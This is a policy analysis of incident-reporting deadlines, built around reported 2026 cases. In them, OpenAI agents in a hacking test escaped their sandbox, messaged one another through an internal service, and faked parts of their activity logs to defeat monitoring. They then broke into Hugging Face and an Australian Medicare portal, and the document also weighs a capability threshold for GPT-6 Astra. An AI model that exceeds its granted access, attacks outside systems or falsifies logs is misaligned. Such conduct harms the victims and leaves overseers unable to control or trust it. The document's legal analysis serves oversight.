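Three sequences of events from 2026 have enough public dates to replace the invented case. In one, AI agents run by OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In another, OpenAI agents got into the systems of the Australian agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The third ends with OpenAI's decision that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached a dangerous level of hacking ability.

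The hypothetical due dates below assume that a law with the given wording covered each event. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force, and the state's emergency office decided that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside it. Australia had no comparable duty.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI gives most of the dates in its August technical report. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, and they targeted Hugging Face because it might hold material that would help them pass.

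| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal OpenAI team notices an agent reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| July 5 | Responders find that an internal service has been compromised at administrator level |
| July 7 | The hacking tests resume |
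| July 11 to 13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI makes the link public |

The attack *occurred* on July 11, when the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's working systems. It continued for two more days, so a law with an occurrence trigger would have to specify whether the clock starts when an event begins or when it ends.

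OpenAI became *aware* of the attack on July 20. The July 19 alert concerned OpenAI's own research systems, and the company saw no link to Hugging Face that day. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the platform, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. These facts are enough for the reasonable degree of certainty that European data protection regulators look for.

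The date of *reasonable belief* is more debatable. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face announced the attack, it blamed an autonomous AI agent but didn't know whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer worried about its own data. The conference timeline that Willison reproduces in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* puts this contact on July 16.

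An authority could argue that the clock started on July 17. By then OpenAI knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, that its own agents had reached the internet without permission in May, and that something had compromised one of its internal services in early July. Few companies could have been running agents that capable.

But OpenAI had made fixes on July 5 and 6, and its staff had not yet noticed that the agents had got out again. The announcement gave them a good reason to check their own agents, but not the facts to establish a belief. July 20 is the better date, although an authority could fairly ask why the company didn't start checking until a separate alert arrived on July 19.

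| Trigger | Date | 72 hours end | 15 days end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | July 11 | July 14 | July 26 |
| Reasonable belief, earliest arguable date | July 17 | July 20 | August 1 |
| Reasonable belief, better date | July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |
| Awareness | July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |

OpenAI's public statement of July 21 came before all of these deadlines except July 14 and July 20. A public statement isn't a report to an authority, but according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. The EU's code of practice allows five days from awareness of a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach. If an attack on another company counts as such a breach, the report would have been due on July 25.

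The trigger dates are closer together here than in the invented case because OpenAI went from the alert to the explanation in about a day. Nine of the ten days between the start of the attack and the public statement passed before the company knew.

In its July 21 statement, quoted by Common Dreams, OpenAI called its findings "preliminary", and the technical report followed more than a month later. This is some evidence that a developer can usefully describe an attack by its own models within a day of recognising it.

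A constructive-knowledge test would produce a much earlier date. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If a careful developer would already have had such monitoring in July, OpenAI ought to have known of the attack as it began, and the 72 hours would have ended on July 14, before anyone at the company had found out. OpenAI could answer that it had concentrated this kind of monitoring on its internal coding agents rather than on research tests. It is hard to judge whether that was careless without knowing what other frontier developers did at the time.

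Under OpenAI's new procedure, if the teams on call can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. The standard for pausing a test is lower than for believing an incident has occurred. Still, a company that examines its most serious alerts within half an hour will struggle to explain why it needed weeks to form a belief about one of them.

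### Warnings in May, June and early July

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI already had signs of trouble before July 11, and much of the criticism of the company concerns that period. These signs can't make the deadline for reporting the attack on Hugging Face any earlier, because nobody could reasonably believe in June that an attack in July had occurred. They matter only if a law makes the agents' earlier conduct itself reportable.

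New York's June 2025 bill might have done so, because it covered failures of control that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Under a law like that, each warning is a possible trigger.

| Possible trigger | 72 hours end | 15 days end |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26: a team notices unauthorised internet access | May 29 | June 10 |
| June 27: responders trace an alert to agents in a hacking test | June 30 | July 12 |
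| July 5: responders find the compromised internal service | July 8 | July 20 |

The case for July 5 is the strongest. OpenAI's responders opened a security incident, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, so they clearly thought something serious had happened. A 72-hour report would have reached an authority on July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face. A 15-day report could have arrived on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

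A small state office probably couldn't have prevented the attack in three days, particularly when OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. But the office could at least have asked why the company restarted the tests on July 7.

The responders who examined the June 27 alert worked out that agents were exchanging messages through an internal service and using it to move around the network. According to OpenAI, the existence and significance of those exchanges were still not apparent on July 5 and 6 to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. A law that counted any responder's knowledge could have started the clock more than a week earlier than one that counted only the leaders' knowledge.

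The date in May is harder to use. OpenAI's report says only that "an internal team" noticed the activity "around the same time" as the agents reached the internet. An authority would need to know the exact day, which team it was, what the team concluded and whom it told.

The outside investigation doesn't fill the gap. OpenAI allowed two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but only from June 26 to July 13, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and responded. A deadline that runs from knowledge depends mainly on what OpenAI knew and when. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that this remains an open question.

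OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The qualification is fair, because hardly anyone would have predicted that agents would attack another company in July when one of OpenAI's agents broke a rule about internet access in May while trying to finish a task.

### Why California's clock never started

On August 10, a California legislative committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. If he is right, the attack was not a critical safety incident as the law defines it, and OpenAI did not have to report it regardless of when it discovered the attack.

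His conclusion is correct for the three kinds of incident that require harm. There is no sign that the attack injured anyone. An autonomous cyberattack can pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but this one fell far short of the required scale.

That leaves only the deception category. SB 53's exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, although KQED says it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and nobody had asked the agents to mislead OpenAI.

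According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, much as the agent in the invented case did. An authority that wanted a report could therefore have argued that the agents used deception to defeat monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, and then carried out a cyberattack that no human had approved. OpenAI could have replied that a hacking test with the usual safeguards switched off encourages this behaviour, or that faking a log to pass a test is little evidence of a risk of mass casualties.

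The argument for reporting seems at least plausible. If it had succeeded and the discovery date was July 20, the report would have been due on August 4, six days before the hearing. OpenAI might have claimed a later discovery date by saying that it learned of the faked logs only during the later investigation.

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That reasoning is sensible for ordinary incidents, such as the theft of an AI company's payroll records, which other laws already cover. It is less convincing for an attack carried out by the company's own models, since the law exists so that the state learns of dangerous behaviour by such models.

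Critics reply that California chose the weaker of two bills. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack because it had several ways to trigger a duty. Calvin claims only that the state could have started setting up mandatory audits by now. Governor Newsom's office answered that legislators designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. Wiener told KQED that he still considers SB 53 a strong but unfinished law.

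Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for an incident report when SB 53 passed. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. A high threshold makes that hard to check, because an office that receives no reports can't tell whether nothing reportable has happened or a developer has missed its deadline.

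After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also got into other organisations' systems, and in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website. SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either, according to Mission Local. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law to force AI companies to disclose such attacks, The Next Web reports.

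Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack but doesn't seem to have published any findings. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so even if the reporting threshold wasn't met, he could ask whether OpenAI responded to the warnings in June and July as it had promised in its framework.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Nearly all the delay in the Hugging Face attack came before OpenAI knew about it, while the Medicare case had long delays both before and after OpenAI knew. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

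Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. All dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19, 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a retrospective review |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
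| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the portal |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the agent's access to June 18, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). That was the date in the United States, while in Australia it was already June 19. Counting from June 18 to September 10 gives 84 days, but this mixes an American date with an Australian one. On Australian time the delay was 83 days, of which 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the incident and 29 afterwards.

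The table below compares the September 10 email with the deadlines each trigger would have set if the agency had been the authority entitled to the report.

| Trigger | Date | 72 hours end | Email late by | 15 days end | Email late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | June 19 | June 22 | 80 days | July 4 | 68 days |
| Awareness or reasonable belief | August 12 | August 15 | 26 days | August 27 | 14 days |

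August 12 is the latest plausible date for awareness, since somebody must have found the incident before the security team documented it. OpenAI might argue that the record captured only a first suspicion, but even if a regulator allowed it another week to check, until August 19, the 15 days would have ended on September 3 and the email would still have been late. The email on September 10 would have met a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had become aware on or after August 26, two weeks after its own record.

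A determination trigger could have excused the whole 29 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company held back because "we wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Under a determination trigger, the deadline starts only once a company has worked out what happened, so it could give the same explanation and still be on time. If OpenAI had made its determination on September 8, a report sent two days later would have met even a 72-hour deadline.

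Kwon said OpenAI should have told the affected organisations "much sooner" and had learned that it is better to notify them with partial information. He also told the inquiry that staff had treated the incident as a technical problem and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*, which relays the BBC's account. This helps explain why the email went to an inbox for tips from the public rather than to a minister. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator didn't hear about the incident for nine days, so a law also has to specify where a report goes.

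Kwon's explanation accounts only for the time after August 12. The earlier 54-day delay occurred because OpenAI had not noticed what the agent did. It found the incident by looking back through what it described as billions of test and training runs. If OpenAI had met a 72-hour deadline running from awareness, Services Australia would have heard by August 15, still 57 days after the event.

Only faster detection could have shortened those 54 days, but searching old records is expensive. By early October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

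Monitoring AI agents as they work seems to help. TVN24 reports that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI now does this, and that it had notified the government of New South Wales of a later intrusion within 48 hours. The figure is encouraging, but the 48 hours could run from the intrusion or from OpenAI's discovery of it. Only a count from the intrusion would show that OpenAI had reduced the longer delay, between intrusion and discovery.

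Hugging Face had detected its attacker days before OpenAI knew, but Kwon agreed that the Medicare intrusion might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. A 72-hour deadline running from occurrence would have given OpenAI a reason not to send the email, because by August 12 it would already have been 51 days late.

### Australia's plans since October

The inquiry's committee wrote to Albanese on October 12, recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would support mandatory reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

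On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review of the Medicare incident. One is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include misaligned behaviour (an AI system doing something its developer or user didn't intend) and cyber incidents involving agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). That wording doesn't mention injury, so a law based on it could cover both the Medicare intrusion and the attack on Hugging Face.

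"Time-bound" implies a reporting period but doesn't identify what starts it, and the length of the period is also unclear, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The Medicare dates suggest that the trigger matters at least as much as the length. A ten-day period starting at awareness would have required notice by August 22, whereas a three-day period starting at a determination in September would have allowed the email that OpenAI sent.

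The government expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time, so who qualifies would also depend on the trigger. If the clock ran from occurrence, a company that found an old incident during a retrospective review would have lost the protection before it knew about the incident, so companies would have less reason to do these reviews.

The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for reporting incidents, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee also wants to stop regulators from basing penalties on information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, though regulators could still investigate independently. None of this is law yet, and it comes too late for the Medicare case. HeadTopics reports that the agent's access in that case broke no current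 law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

Hugging Face and Services Australia were the victims of something a model did. A law could also require notice of what a model *can* do, before it does any damage. OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a threshold based on capability. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), a model reaches Critical, the policy's highest level for hacking ability, when it can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own.

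On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI designated the model Critical on September 1, according to its post *Path to Astra*. It began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later.

The two statements are 25 days apart, and any reporting period counted from them keeps the same gap.

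| Trigger | Date | 72 hours end | 15 days end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer cannot rule out that the model is Critical | August 7 | August 10 | August 22 |
| The developer determines that the model is Critical | September 1 | September 4 | September 16 |

A 72-hour notice counted from the first statement would have reached an authority more than three weeks before customers got the model. A 72-hour notice counted from the determination could have arrived a day after the release began. If the notice is meant to let an authority ask about safeguards before release, the determination trigger would have failed here, even though OpenAI announced its decision before releasing the model.

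Neither occurrence nor reasonable belief gives a clear date. The capability emerged at an unknown point during training. A reasonable belief that Astra was Critical probably formed between August 7 and September 1, as test results accumulated, but only someone with those results could say when.

OpenAI's conduct in August is weak evidence for an early date. The Next Web reports that the company had slowed work on Astra because of the cyber risk. An authority could argue that a company wouldn't accept such a delay unless it believed the model was dangerous. But precautions make sense even when the probability of danger is fairly low, and a company might be slower to take them if it expected an authority to treat them as an admission.

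"Cannot rule out" has problems as a legal trigger because a developer can rule out very little before testing begins. Read literally, the phrase might start the clock on the first day of training. The date would also depend on when the company chose to make the statement, so a developer that wanted more time could keep testing and say nothing. To avoid both problems, a statute would have to tie the phrase to a definite event, such as the completion of a specified set of tests.

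An early trigger would also produce notices about models that turn out to be below the threshold. That seems a minor drawback, since few companies train frontier models and each releases only a few a year. The developer could state in the notice that testing was continuing, and withdraw the notice later.

None of the three state laws sets an incident-style deadline for reporting that a model has reached a capability threshold. The nearest duty in California, according to the statutory text quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

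A fixed schedule avoids arguments about what starts the clock. If a developer sends its summaries on the first day of each quarter, assessments completed on August 7 and September 1 would both go to the state on October 1, so the developer would gain nothing by delaying its conclusion within the quarter. The drawback is that the state would receive the summary 55 days after the first statement and 28 days after Astra's release began. A summary of risks from internal use also needn't cover what customers could do with the model.

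OpenAI has another safety policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May to comply with SB 53. Under it, the company assigns each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Forlini reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI has published no tiers for its major releases since then, including Astra. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with SB 53 and describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

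Whoever is right, a legislator who wanted developers to report that a model had reached a threshold would have to decide which document's threshold counts. A state might require notice within 72 hours after a developer assigns a model the highest tier in the framework it published for SB 53. If the Midas Project's account is correct, OpenAI's decision on September 1 that Astra was Critical would not have started that clock, because OpenAI made it under a different policy.
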